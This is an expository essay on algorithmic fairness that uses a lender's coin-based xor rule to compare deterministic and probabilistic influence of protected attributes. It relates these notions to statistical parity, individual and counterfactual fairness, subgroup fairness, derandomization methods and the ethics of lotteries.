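*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes a cruder way to equalise rates. The decision-maker picks a random number from 1 to 10 for each woman and rejects her if it is 9 or 10, while men face a different rule. Suppose the men's rule is an ordinary assessment that 80% of each sex would pass. Both sexes then have an 80% acceptance rate. But every woman has an 80% chance of getting in, however strong she is, while a strong man is certain to get in and a weak man has no chance.

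A lender can use such a cancellation to hide discrimination, which Datta and colleagues call masked proxy use. In their example, a bank favours white postcodes but also makes offers to people with little interest in a loan. Suppose half of all applicants show strong interest, whatever their race or postcode. The bank could make offers to interested people in white postcodes and uninterested people in black ones. Half of each group would get an offer, so statistical parity would hold. But if 80% of interested people and 10% of the others accept, 40% of applicants from white postcodes get a loan, against 5% from black postcodes.

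Here the probabilistic notion is the more sensitive test. Among interested applicants, those with a white postcode have a 100% chance of an offer and those with a black postcode have none. The test detects this only because the bank records interest. If a clerk sensed interest on the telephone without recording it, postcode would only reshuffle offers, as it did for the loan officer, and the probabilistic notion would not detect the scheme either.

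### Three objections to statistical parity

Dwork and colleagues gave three examples in which statistical parity holds but the treatment of individuals is "blatantly unfair". A test for probabilistic influence would detect two of them.

The lender who chose women unlikely to repay is an example of what they call the self-fulfilling prophecy. They also mention a milder version in hiring, where a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but takes less care to invite the best ones. If the firm records qualifications, group membership has probabilistic influence, because a well-qualified minority candidate is less likely to get an interview than an equally qualified majority candidate.

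Subset targeting works similarly. An advertiser shows an advertisement to members of a minority who are likely to want the product, and to an equal share of other people, chosen because they are very unlikely to want it. Both groups see the advertisement at the same rate, but nearly all the clicks come from the minority. Among people with the same level of interest, minority membership changes the chance of seeing the advertisement, so membership has probabilistic influence.

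The remaining example, reduced utility, involves no influence at all. Suppose one culture steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the rest of society does the opposite. An organisation that looks for talent by selecting economics students may take equal shares of both groups, yet it will get the wrong people from the first culture. Its rule never uses group membership, and Dwork and colleagues trace the mistake to that omission, since the same degree means different things in the two groups. This failure can therefore occur even when there is parity and no influence, deterministic or probabilistic.

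### One coin for everybody

The comparison so far has been between chances. How closely a group's actual outcomes follow those chances depends on whether applicants share a random draw.

If the xor rule is applied to 100 applicants on each side of the river, with a separate coin flip for each applicant, the share approved on one side has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The gap between the two sides' shares has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. With 10,000 applicants on each side, the gap's standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points.

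Suppose the lender tosses one coin each morning and uses the result for every application that day. On heads, the xor rule approves all the northerners and none of the southerners, and on tails it does the reverse. Every applicant still has a 50% chance before the toss, so postcode has no probabilistic influence, but the gap between the groups' approval rates is 100 percentage points every day, however many people apply. The gap in the total rates evens out only over time. If equal numbers apply each day, it still has a standard deviation of 10 points after 100 days.

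*Fairness Under Composition* (2018) defines conditional parity using probabilities over both the randomness of the procedure and the selection of people. The morning coin satisfies this definition because the average includes days when the coin lands each way. A southerner refused on a day when every southerner is refused may still think the procedure is unfair.

The rule "outcome = R" behaves differently with a shared coin. It approves everybody on heads and nobody on tails, so the gap is always zero. The two rules give identical odds, and only deterministic influence separates them. More generally, if everyone in a cell shares one draw r, the gap between northerners and southerners there is

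m(x′, north, r) − m(x′, south, r)

with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0. This is zero on every draw, in every cell, exactly when postcode has no deterministic influence. So for shared draws Tschantz's pairing is the wrong way round, at least if group fairness concerns what groups actually get. The deterministic notion is then the one that tracks the gap.

Shared draws are common in machine learning, because random events during training affect everyone the finished model judges. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network 50 times on the same income data and measured the average gap between women and men in true positive and false positive rates. The gap varied widely from run to run, while overall performance varied much less. Changing only the network's starting weights had little effect,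 but changing only the random order of the training data produced about as much variation as changing both. The gap varied because predictions for under-represented groups were less stable.

Ganesh and colleagues also found that choosing the data order could move the gap up or down within a single pass through the data, with little effect on overall performance. A lender who could decide how the morning coin lands would have similar control. The experiment shows how much one draw can move a group's results, though it wasn't a case of pure reshuffling, since nothing guaranteed women and men equal odds across runs.

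### Effects that pass through other features

Both notions of influence hold the other features fixed, which is why they miss the gap between high and low earners. A total effect lets those features respond. P has a total effect if, for some outcome y and some p and p′,

Pr(outcome = y | do(p)) ≠ Pr(outcome = y | do(p′))

This notion and influence can each occur without the other, as the southern insurance bills and the bonus that offset them showed, so Tschantz calls the notion neither broader nor narrower than influence.

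Whether a total effect matches the gap in group rates depends on why the groups differ. Suppose the good jobs are north of the river, and living in the south prevents people from becoming high earners. Moving everyone south would cut the approval rate from 80% to 40%, so the total effect of postcode would equal the 40-point gap. Suppose instead that rents are lower in the south and low earners move there to save money. Moving a high earner south would change nothing about the application, so postcode would have no total effect, but the gap would still be 40 points. Total effects and gaps in rates are sure to agree only when P and the decision have no common cause. That condition is more plausible for sex than for postcode, which people partly choose.

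The difference matters when a lender cancels a proxy's total effect, as Kilbertus and colleagues recommend. In their simplest model, race also affects the score by a route that doesn't pass through the proxy. Suppose living in the south lowers an applicant's score by 5 points, and members of a minority score 10 points lower for reasons unrelated to their address. Adding 5 points to southerners' scores leaves the 10-point difference between races.

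Total effects also share a weakness with statistical parity. Both average over the whole population, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out. In the table of clean records and missed payments, suppose that crossing the river wouldn't change anyone's repayment record. The total effect of postcode on approval is then zero, even though crossing would change each applicant's chance of approval by 20 points.

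A related dispute concerns counterfactual fairness, the standard that a person's chance of each outcome would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different and the other features had changed accordingly. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) calls it "a counterfactual analog of demographic parity" and gives a case where one leads to the other. Let A be the protected attribute and suppose a feature is X = αA + e, where e is independent of A. A rule that uses only e, calculated as X − αA, is counterfactually fair and gives every group the same outcome rates. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the Berkeley example if there is no confounding (no hidden common causes).

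Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, went further and argued that the two standards are basically equivalent, because anyone can trivially modify an algorithm that satisfies parity to make it counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that for any predictor that satisfies parity, one can construct a causal world that fits the data and in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Silva seems right that the standards aren't equivalent. The lender that gives northerners a 70% chance with a clean record and 30% without one, and all southerners 50%, satisfies parity. But a northerner with a clean record would have had a lower chance with a southern postcode, so the lender's rule isn't counterfactually fair, even if someone could modify it to be.

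### Between whole groups and single people

The largest groups in these comparisons are ones like women or southerners, and the smallest possible group is one person. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) proposed standards for the groups in between. In its example, half the population is black, half are women, and race and sex are independent. A classifier approves only black men and white women. Its approval rate is 50% for men, women, black people and white people, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. This is the xor rule with sex in place of the coin. Because sex is a recorded feature, race has the strongest possible probabilistic influence.

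Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. Their remedy, subgroup fairness, compares the approval rate of many subgroups with the overall rate and requires, for each subgroup,

(share of the population in the subgroup) × (gap from the overall rate) ≤ γ

where γ is a chosen tolerance. In the example, each combination of race and sex makes up 25% of the population and is 50 points away from the overall rate, which gives 0.125.

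A cell is narrower than most of these subgroups, because people in it match on every recorded feature other than P, including unprotected ones such as income. The probabilistic notion also compares people only within a cell, so approval rates can differ from one cell to the next. Equality between northerners and southerners in every cell therefore doesn't guarantee equality between larger groups. By contrast, if black women, black men, white women and white men all have a 50% approval rate, then so do women as a whole and black people as a whole.

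*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* calls conditional parity an "individual-level" measure because it accounts for differences between members of the same group. The measure comes closer to comparing individuals as more facts are recorded about each person. A lender that records only income, in three bands, sorts applicants into three large cells, and parity within them looks much like ordinary group fairness. A lender that records hundreds of facts may have a cell for almost every applicant. Tschantz's association of the probabilistic notion with groups therefore fits short application forms better than long ones.

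Small groups cause statistical problems. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 subgroups from six attributes (three with two values each, one with three, ethnic background with nine and nationality with twelve). They point out that a model's accuracy for a group of one can only be 0 or 1. Kearns and colleagues add that nobody can demand equal error rates for every possible subgroup, because the people a classifier gets wrong are themselves a subgroup. For individuals, equality makes sense only if it means that the rule's own randomness gives them equal chances.

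Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by the subgroup's size because they can't estimate rates reliably for tiny groups. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this leaves small minorities unprotected. With a tolerance of 0.01, a rule can refuse every member of a subgroup that makes up less than 1% of the population, accept everyone else, and still meet the standard. The weighting also discourages data collection, because a 70-point gap counts as 0.007 if the subgroup is 1% of the data, but as 0.14 if more sampling raises its share to 20%.

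The problem that Kearns and colleagues raised persists. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for making models fair often equalise rates for each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps for combinations of attributes. Treating each combination as a new protected attribute doesn't solve this, according to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), because the number of combinations grows exponentially and each contains few people.

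*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the gap being measured. It proposes counting only the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. It also introduces a training method that gives well-supported gaps more weight than gaps that chance could explain. When subgroups were small, the training method balanced fairness and usefulness better than the methods it was compared with.

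The same arithmetic applies to cells. In the lender's clean-record cell, northerners have a 70% chance and southerners 50%. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a typical 95% interval for the gap runs from about 16 to 24 points, so the excess is about 16. With ten in each group, the interval extends roughly 40 points either side of the observed gap, so an observed gap of 20 points would count as zero.

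## Does the deterministic notion match individual fairness?

The probabilistic notion matches the standard definition of individual fairness better than the deterministic notion does. That definition, from Dwork and colleagues, compares people's chances of each outcome, and a feature can have deterministic influence without changing anyone's chances. The deterministic notion fits a stricter idea, that similar people should get the same outcome, but only if people share a random draw or the random term is part of what makes them similar.

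Dwork and colleagues describe a decision rule as a function M that gives each person x a set of probabilities, Mx, for the possible outcomes. (Here x stands for the whole person, postcode included.) The rule is individually fair if, for every two people x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

The right side, d(x, y), measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for the greatest. The left side measures how different their chances are. One choice for D is the total variation distance, which is the gap between the two chances of approval when the outcomes are approval and refusal. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may then differ by at most 10 percentage points. Mathematicians call this kind of limit a Lipschitz condition.

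Randomness makes the condition much easier to satisfy. If a lender approves everyone who earns at least 30,000 and rejects everyone else, applicants who earn 29,999 and 30,000 get different decisions although their incomes are nearly the same. *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) points out that when people vary continuously, with no gaps between them, a rule without randomness can satisfy the condition only by giving everybody the same decision. A randomised rule can instead raise the chance of approval gradually with income.

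### Equal chances within a cell

Applying the condition to a feature P means setting the distance between two people to 0 if they differ only in P, and to 1 for all other pairs. (Dwork and colleagues allow different people to be at distance 0.) The condition then doesn't constrain how two people from different cells are treated, because the total variation distance D is never more than 1. For two people from the same cell, it requires D to be 0, which means they must have the same chance of every outcome.

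The condition therefore holds exactly when changing P never changes the odds in any cell, meaning that P has no probabilistic influence. The xor rule satisfies it, so by the standard definition a lender who uses the rule treats similar people similarly, even though postcode has the maximum possible deterministic influence.

Dwork and colleagues apply the condition only to real people, so it can miss an influence when everyone in a cell lives on the same side of the river, as conditional parity can.

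*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023) also uses distances of 0 and 1, but puts two people at distance 0 if they have the same probability of the outcome being predicted, such as repayment. A lender would then have to give all borrowers who were equally likely to repay the same chance of a loan, whichever cell they belonged to. Postcode could still influence decisions if southerners defaulted more often than northerners with the same income and record.

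### Who counts as similar?

A realistic measure of similarity would also use distances between 0 and 1, and so compare people across cells. Applicants who earn 34,990 and 35,010 may fall into different income bands. A lender could violate individual fairness by approving the higher band and refusing the lower one, even if it ignored postcode completely.

It is also unclear whether P should count towards the distance. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, describes the dilemma for a protected attribute such as race. If race counts, the Lipschitz condition permits different predictions for people who differ only in race, which is what it seemed designed to prevent. If race doesn't count, someone has to decide how strongly a feature can correlate with race and still count. Eva thinks nobody has a principled way to settle such questions.

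Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, include the protected attribute when judging whether two people are similar. They assume that people who differ in it are too different to be similar, so individual fairness restricts decisions only within each group. They then criticise a common way of equalising error rates between groups, in which a lender sets two credit-score thresholds for each group. The lender approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one and gives everyone in between the same fixed chance of approval.

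In Small and colleagues' example, white applicants who score 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with the lower score is 6.6 times more likely to default. A white applicant who scores 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times more likely to default than one who scores 25. They replace these jumps in probability with smooth curves that rise with the score, which hardly affects accuracy or the equality of error rates.

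They also noticed that some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant could get at any score, while no black applicant could get a 50% chance. To fix this, they propose a new standard, equalised individual odds, which requires that every chance available to one group at some score be available to every other group at some score.

This is a weak requirement, as they acknowledge, and it differs from both notions of influence. A lender could give northerners a 70% chance of approval with a clean record and 30% with a missed payment, and do the opposite for southerners. Both groups have access to the same two chances, so the lender meets the requirement. But moving to the other region with the same record would change any applicant's chance by 40 percentage points.

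Sometimes individual fairness even requires P to have influence. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) imagines a college admissions panel that believes adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from group A by 100 points on average, so it counts an applicant from group A with 1500 points as similar to one from group B with 1600. Suppose the panel puts these two at distance 0 and the chance of admission rises with the score. The applicant from group A must then have a better chance than an applicant from group B who also has 1500 points, so group membership has probabilistic influence and therefore deterministic influence.

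Räz uses two extreme cases to show how much individual fairness depends on the distance measure. If everyone is at distance 0 from everyone else, only a rule that treats everyone identically is fair. If the data distinguish every person and any two people are at distance 1, every rule is fair. A lender that records hundreds of facts about applicants and includes them all in the measure could treat each applicant as it pleased and still count as fair.

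### When does individual fairness guarantee equal group rates?

Individual fairness guarantees statistical parity if the two groups contain similar people in similar proportions. Dwork and colleagues measure this similarity between groups with the earthmover distance. If each group is a pile of earth spread over the different kinds of applicant, the earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance d between the kinds of applicant it moves between. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in approval rates that an individually fair rule can produce equals the earthmover distance between the groups.

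The lender from the earlier example approves only high earners, who make up 80% of northerners and 40% of southerners. Turning the northern distribution into the southern one means moving 40% of it from high earners to low earners. If the measure ignores postcode and puts high and low earners 1 apart, the earthmover distance is 0.4, so the lender's 40-point gap in approval rates is the largest that individual fairness permits. If high and low earners are only 0.5 apart, the largest permitted gap is 20 points. The lender would then have to give low earners some chance of a loan, or stop guaranteeing one to high earners.

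When groups differ a lot, there may be no useful rule that satisfies both parity and individual fairness. With high and low earners a distance of 1 apart, this lender could satisfy both only by giving both income levels the same chance. Dwork and colleagues propose fair affirmative action, which enforces parity, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxes it between the groups. The method matches each member of one group to members of the other so that the total distance is as small as possible, and gives that person the average of the matched people's chances.

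In the example, the method would match high-earning southerners to high-earning northerners. It would match each low-earning southerner to high-earning northerners with a weight of two-thirds and to low-earning northerners with a weight of one-third. If the lender keeps its rule for northerners, a low-earning southerner has a two-thirds chance of a loan, while a low-earning northerner has no chance. The southern approval rate becomes 40% + (60% × 2/3) = 80%, the same as the northern rate. Postcode has a large probabilistic influence among low earners because the method uses it to produce parity.

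### Similar outcomes instead of similar chances

Tschantz's pairing is more plausible if individual fairness concerns what people actually get, which is how researchers often describe it. Binns, for example, summarises it as requiring that sufficiently similar people receive the same outcome, and Ben-David and colleagues call a rule unfair to someone if a sufficiently similar person gets a different decision.

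On this view, randomness is itself a problem. Training a model to satisfy group fairness constraints often produces a randomised rule, and *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) studies how to replace it with one that always gives the same answer to the same input. One reason it gives is that a randomised rule can give the same person different outcomes on different occasions. Another is security, because if a randomised filter stops 99% of spam, a spammer can send hundreds of copies of a message and expect some to get through.

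The standard method is thresholding, which approves everyone whose chance is above 50%. This can badly distort overall rates, since thresholding approves every applicant if they all have a 51% chance. Another method, hashing, scrambles each person's features into a fixed number between 0 and 1, as the lender's program did with the application form. It then approves people whose number is no higher than their chance. Overall rates stay close to the original ones, but two nearly identical applicants can get very different numbers.

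Cotter and colleagues use "orderliness" as a loose term for how consistently a rule treats similar cases. The original randomised rule is the least orderly, hashing is more so, and thresholding is the most. For rules that choose at random among a few fixed models, they also propose variable binning. This method divides people into groups of near neighbours and assigns a stretch of each group to each model, in proportion to the model's probability of being chosen, so that neighbours are usually judged by the same model.

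They tested the three methods on six data sets. In one experiment, they trained randomised models to detect as many true positives as possible at four false positive rates, while keeping the results for a protected group close to those for everyone. The table shows how much each method changed the sum of the four true positive rates on test data, so smaller numbers are better.

| Data set | Thresholding | Hashing | Variable binning |
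|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime rates | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Law school | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Personal income | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Business listings | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Thresholding, the most orderly method, was the worst at preserving group results. Cotter and colleagues judged that it did poorly on three of the six datasets. On the law school data, it also changed the gap between the protected group and everyone else by up to 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for hashing.

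No method can avoid this problem when many people look identical in the data. If 30% of applicants share every recorded feature and a randomized rule gives each of them a 50% chance of approval, a deterministic rule must either approve them all or refuse them all. Cotter and colleagues prove a lower bound which implies that at least one rate that someone might care about would then differ from the randomized rule's by 15 percentage points or more.

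They concede that order isn't always fairer. People often accept a lottery as fair if they trust how it works, whatever they get from it. In such cases, disorder or even randomness may be desirable, and the tension between group results and similar treatment disappears.

In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) measured how differently hashing treats similar people. They imagine someone choosing a fixed rule at random and applying it to everybody. Fairness then requires that similar people have a small probability of getting different outcomes. They prove that hashing can be almost as unfair as possible by this test. In their construction, everyone is nearly identical and has a close to 50% chance of either outcome, yet hashing gives any two people different outcomes about half the time, as often as separate coin tosses would.

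A much simpler method preserves fairness perfectly. The lender draws one random threshold between 0 and 1 for everybody and approves each applicant whose chance is at least that high. Two applicants with chances of 60% and 50% then get different outcomes only 10% of the time, as under the lender's original thresholds. But approvals then rise and fall together, as they did with the morning coin. Wu and colleagues therefore developed a compromise that usually gives nearby people the same threshold and distant people different ones.

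Their test provides the match that Tschantz suggested. Take two people who differ only in postcode, and let R be the random choice that applies to everybody. The probability that they get different outcomes is

Pr(m(x′, north, R) ≠ m(x′, south, R))

This is the share of draws on which postcode changes the decision. If fairness requires this share to be zero in every cell, postcode can have deterministic influence only on a set of draws with probability zero. The xor rule fails this test because postcode changes the decision on every draw. The single threshold makes the share as small as possible given the two chances, so changing postcode within a cell never flips some decisions one way and others the opposite way.

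### Comparing two people, or one person twice

The deterministic notion no longer matches individual fairness when each applicant gets a separate random draw. Two applicants are twins if they have the same recorded features except postcode. If the lender tosses a coin for each twin and approves on heads, one may get a loan and the other not, even though the rule ignores postcode. The table compares this rule with the xor rule.

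| | Outcome = R | Outcome = P xor R |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one applicant's postcode, same coin toss | never changes the outcome | always changes the outcome |
| Twins with separate coins | differ half the time | differ half the time |
| Twins with one shared coin | never differ | always differ |

Deterministic influence compares an applicant with the same applicant in an imagined case where only the postcode is different. Individual fairness compares two people. With separate coins, the twins' outcomes follow the same pattern under both rules, so comparing them reveals nothing about deterministic influence. More generally, if the northern twin has a chance a and the southern twin a chance b, they get different outcomes with probability

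a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

For this to be zero, both chances must be 0 or both must be 1. So if twins must always get the same outcome, the lender can't decide their outcomes by separate random draws. This requirement rules out deterministic influence (except on draws with probability zero), but it also rules out flipping a separate coin for each twin, even when the odds don't depend on postcode.

The lender in the original example can fund only about half of the applicants in the middle band, so unless it finds more money, it could guarantee them equal outcomes only by refusing them all. Ben-David and colleagues give a similar example of a rule that accepts one of many similar people. If there are 100 of them, 99 can complain that someone like them did better. Refusing the successful applicant would remove every complaint, but it would leave one person worse off and help nobody.

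Matters are different if R is a trait of the applicant and the trait is relevant to the decision. Suppose R is how well the applicant explains a missed payment, and suppose this helps to predict repayment. People with the same X′ and the same R are then similar, and people whose explanations differ may not be. Once R counts as part of the person, nothing is left to chance. If two people who differ only in P are at distance 0 and all others at distance 1, the Lipschitz condition becomes

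m(x′, p, r) = m(x′, p′, r)

for all values of x′, r, p and p′. That is exactly the absence of deterministic influence, so here Tschantz's pairing is right.

The deterministic notion and individual fairness also differ when decisions depend on an irrelevant trait. If arguing or apologising on the telephone has nothing to do with repayment, applicants who argue are similar to applicants who apologise. A loan officer who approves those who argue and rejects those who apologise, on both sides of the river, treats similar people differently without using postcode.

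### Counterfactual fairness

A better home for the deterministic notion may be counterfactual fairness, which Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, distinguish from Dwork and colleagues' standard because it compares a person with a counterfactual version of that person. However, its usual definition also compares probabilities. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives it in this form:

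Pr(Ŷₐ(U) = y | x, a) = Pr(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | x, a)

Here a is the actual value of the person's protected attribute, a′ is another possible value, x is the person's other recorded features, and U is the background factors that neither the attribute nor the other features cause. Ŷₐ′(U) is the decision the person would have received if the attribute had been a′. The two sides are that person's chances of outcome y with the actual attribute and with the other one.

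The xor rule passes this test if postcode is the protected attribute, postcode doesn't affect income or repayment record, and the coin is part of U. The coin is independent of a northerner's recorded features, so the chance of approval is 50% on both sides of the equation. A rule can therefore be counterfactually fair in this sense even if a different postcode would have reversed every decision.

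A stricter version requires equality case by case:

Ŷₐ(u) = Ŷₐ′(u) for every value u

The xor rule fails this stricter version on every toss. The loan officer who approves northerners if they argue and southerners if they apologise also fails it, because u includes how someone speaks. If the protected attribute has no effect on the other features, a rule satisfies the stricter version exactly when the attribute has no deterministic influence on its decisions.

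If the attribute does affect other features, the two notions differ. In the example of the southern insurance bills, where influence and total effects also differed, a rule that uses only the repayment record is free of deterministic influence but violates strict counterfactual fairness. Adding a bonus that exactly offset the effect of the bills on each southerner would introduce deterministic influence but satisfy strict counterfactual fairness.

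Even the usual definition depends on what stays fixed. Fish and Stark write it with the same features x on both sides. Read literally, this makes it almost the same as the absence of probabilistic influence. They also report an objection to causal definitions in general, that choosing which features to hold fixed already decides what counts as fair. In the insurance example, holding the repayment record fixed, rather than letting it change, means accepting the harm done by the bills.

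*Counterfactual Fairness* defends the causal approach by arguing that criteria based purely on probabilistic independence can't address how unfairness arises. Such criteria can't distinguish the xor rule from a coin that ignores postcode, which supports this point. But the usual definition can't distinguish them either, so the comparison also counts against that definition.

### Evidence from a few cases

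Ben-David and colleagues propose another way to decide whether a standard is individual. They argue that any violation of an individual standard should be provable from the treatment of a small set of people, whoever else is in the population. For example, a rejected university applicant can show unfairness by pointing to a friend who got in with lower grades. If the applicant instead points to having later graduated with distinction elsewhere, that may show only that the first university made a mistake.

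Under the standard of Dwork and colleagues, two similar people with sufficiently different treatment are enough to show a violation. No small set of cases can settle whether statistical parity holds, because further cases can change the result. If a lender approves 5 of 10 northerners and 4 of 10 southerners, the rates differ, but two more southern applicants, both approved, would make them equal, at 5 of 10 and 6 of 12.

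By this criterion, the absence of probabilistic influence is an individual standard, contrary to Tschantz's pairing. If two people from the same cell have chances of 60% and 50%, the standard is violated, regardless of any change in the rest of the population. Showing this requires knowing the chances themselves, because a single approval and a single refusal wouldn't prove that they differ. Deterministic influence can also be shown with little evidence, but that evidence is two results for one applicant on the same draw rather than a comparison between two people.

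Ben-David and colleagues add that an individual standard should identify who is worse off, and they fault the original Lipschitz condition for treating both people alike. Tschantz's definitions don't identify that person either, because they require only that two results or two probabilities differ. When two people's chances of a favorable decision are 60% and 50%, it is easy to add that the person with 50% is worse off. The xor rule gives everyone the same chance, so a person could claim to be worse off only because of how a particular toss came out.

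### Do group and individual fairness conflict?

If the line between group and individual fairness is unclear, pairing each with a notion of influence can't be exact. Binns argues that the two don't conflict in principle. They seem to conflict when, for example, an employer adjusts its model to interview more women and a man complains that women with similar qualifications got interviews when he didn't. In Binns's view, the disagreement in such cases is about why the groups differ. A college that believes adversity explains a gap in test scores could express this belief by requiring parity or by adjusting its measure of similarity, as in the SAT example.

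Binns also regards individual fairness as a kind of group generalisation, because it treats everyone with the same relevant features alike and ignores their other characteristics. On that view, people in the same cell form a group, and the absence of probabilistic influence is fairness between parts of that group. Räz replies that sufficiently detailed features can distinguish any two people, which would make individual fairness truly individual. But Räz also shows that the condition may then permit any rule.

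Even when the two standards agree in principle, satisfying one doesn't guarantee the other. Räz describes an individually fair scoring rule for job applicants that someone alters by giving everyone who scored between 0.4 and 0.5 a score of 0.4 and lowering all higher scores by 0.1. No two people end up further apart than before, so the rule stays individually fair. But if two groups have equal shares above 0.5 and one has more members between 0.4 and 0.5, that group's average falls further. This opens a gap between the groups without using group membership.

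Eva goes further than Binns and argues that group standards can serve the same purpose as individual ones. Eva's preferred standard, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their actual rates of the predicted outcome. If 30% of one group and 20% of another default, their average predicted risks should differ by 10 percentage points. This standard doesn't require measuring how similar two individuals are.

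Eva admits that this group standard can miss unfairness within a group. If an algorithm swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified applicant from the same group, the group's average stays the same. The Lipschitz condition can detect the swap if other applicants with similar qualifications keep their proper scores. Eva replies that the swap isn't unfair to the group as a whole, and that other group standards, such as equal error rates, will detect such swaps if there are many of them.

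Like Eva's swap, reshuffling leaves averages unchanged, but the Lipschitz condition doesn't detect it. Eva's swap gives people with different qualifications each other's scores, so at least one of them gets a different score from others with the same qualifications. Reshuffling exchanges outcomes between people who look the same and have the same chances, so the condition has no difference to measure.

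## Is anyone wronged when a feature only decides between similar people?

The definitions of influence don't settle whether reshuffling is wrong. Suppose the lender applies the xor rule to sex instead of postcode, so that men in the middle band get a loan on heads and women get one on tails. A woman whose coin lands heads is refused a loan she would have got if she had been a man, although she had the same 50% chance as everyone else in the band. People who think only her chance matters will say nobody has wronged her, while others will say her sex should not have affected the decision.

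### Equal chances for equal claims

The case for equal chances comes from the philosophy of lotteries, especially John Broome's paper "Fairness" (1990), which Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*. In Broome's theory, a person has a claim to a good when others owe it to them, perhaps because of need, a right or a debt of gratitude. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal treatment. If two applicants have equal claims and the lender can fund only one loan, the only perfectly fair option is to lend to neither, which wastes the money. A lottery gives both applicants the same chance but only one of them the loan, so Broome considers it fairer than simply picking someone and less fair than lending to neither. Piller adds that children who want different family outings may prefer staying at home to seeing a sibling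 win the toss, and that on Broome's theory this preference has some justification.

The economist Peter Diamond had raised a related point in 1967 against John Harsanyi, who assumed that society should rank options by their expected value. Suppose a good can't be divided, and giving it to Ann or to Bob would be worth 10 either way. A coin toss is then worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10

which makes it no better than handing the good to Ann. Diamond objected that the toss is better because it is fair. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that fairness belongs in the description of the result. If "Ann gets the good after a fair toss" is worth 11, the toss comes out ahead and the assumption survives. Broome's wider moral theory allows something similar, since Piller describes it as weighing fairness against other goods.

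Two other critics, Peter Stone and Tim Henning, doubt that chances are worth anything to the people who lose. They deny that a chance of a good can stand in for the good, and Henning also doubts that anyone has a duty to hold a lottery. Piller replies that Broome's argument needs only the premise that giving people chances is one way of treating them, equally or unequally, and doesn't need chances to substitute for anything. Either way, these doubts apply equally to the xor rule and the plain coin, because both give the loser the same chance.

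Broome thinks that a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance, so he recommends weighted lotteries. Brad Hooker objects with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. He asks why anyone should risk even a 1-in-1,000 chance that the medicine goes to the person who would lose a finger. Piller agrees that a lottery would be wrong when claims differ greatly, but argues that Broome's theory implies this too. Equal chances are therefore enough only when claims are equal or nearly equal, which is how the lender regards the applicants in the middle band.

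### Somebody has to win on heads

If one coin toss decides between two people, one of them must win on heads and the other on tails. The rule "outcome = R" would approve both or neither on the same toss. So a coin toss between two people has the same form as the xor rule, and something about them has to determine who gets heads.

Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, uses a coin toss as the model of a good lottery, with claimant Y getting the good on heads and claimant Z getting it on tails. For simplicity, Spiekermann suggests calling the wealthier claimant Y, because wealth is clearly a bad reason for giving anyone the good. Wealth then has the maximum possible deterministic influence, because the same toss would have produced the opposite result for both claimants if the poorer one had been the wealthier one. But few people would say that this lottery wrongs the poor.

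However, Spiekermann doesn't think equal odds are always enough. The loser should also be able to accept the explanation that the result could easily have gone the other way. A coin toss supports that explanation, since a slightly different flick of the thumb would have changed the result. The explanation is equally true for the woman who lost under the xor rule.

### A feature that shouldn't count

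The opposing view is that a protected attribute should not be among the reasons a person lost, whatever the odds were. Under the xor rule, the woman's sex was one of the reasons she lost, along with the coin, whereas in a plain coin toss the coin would have been the only reason.

Her complaint has to be about sex in particular. It can't just be that the lender treated her differently from similar people. Binns traces the demand for consistency to Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike, but deciding by a plain coin flip violates that maxim too. It also can't just be that sex has no bearing on repayment, because a coin flip has no bearing on it either.

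Standard definitions of discrimination don't clearly support her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* defines it, as a first approximation, as acts, practices or policies that impose a relative disadvantage on people because they belong to a salient social group. Different treatment alone isn't enough. Apartheid treated white people differently from black people, but it's implausible to say it discriminated against white people. The xor rule treats women and men differently without disadvantaging either group relative to the other.

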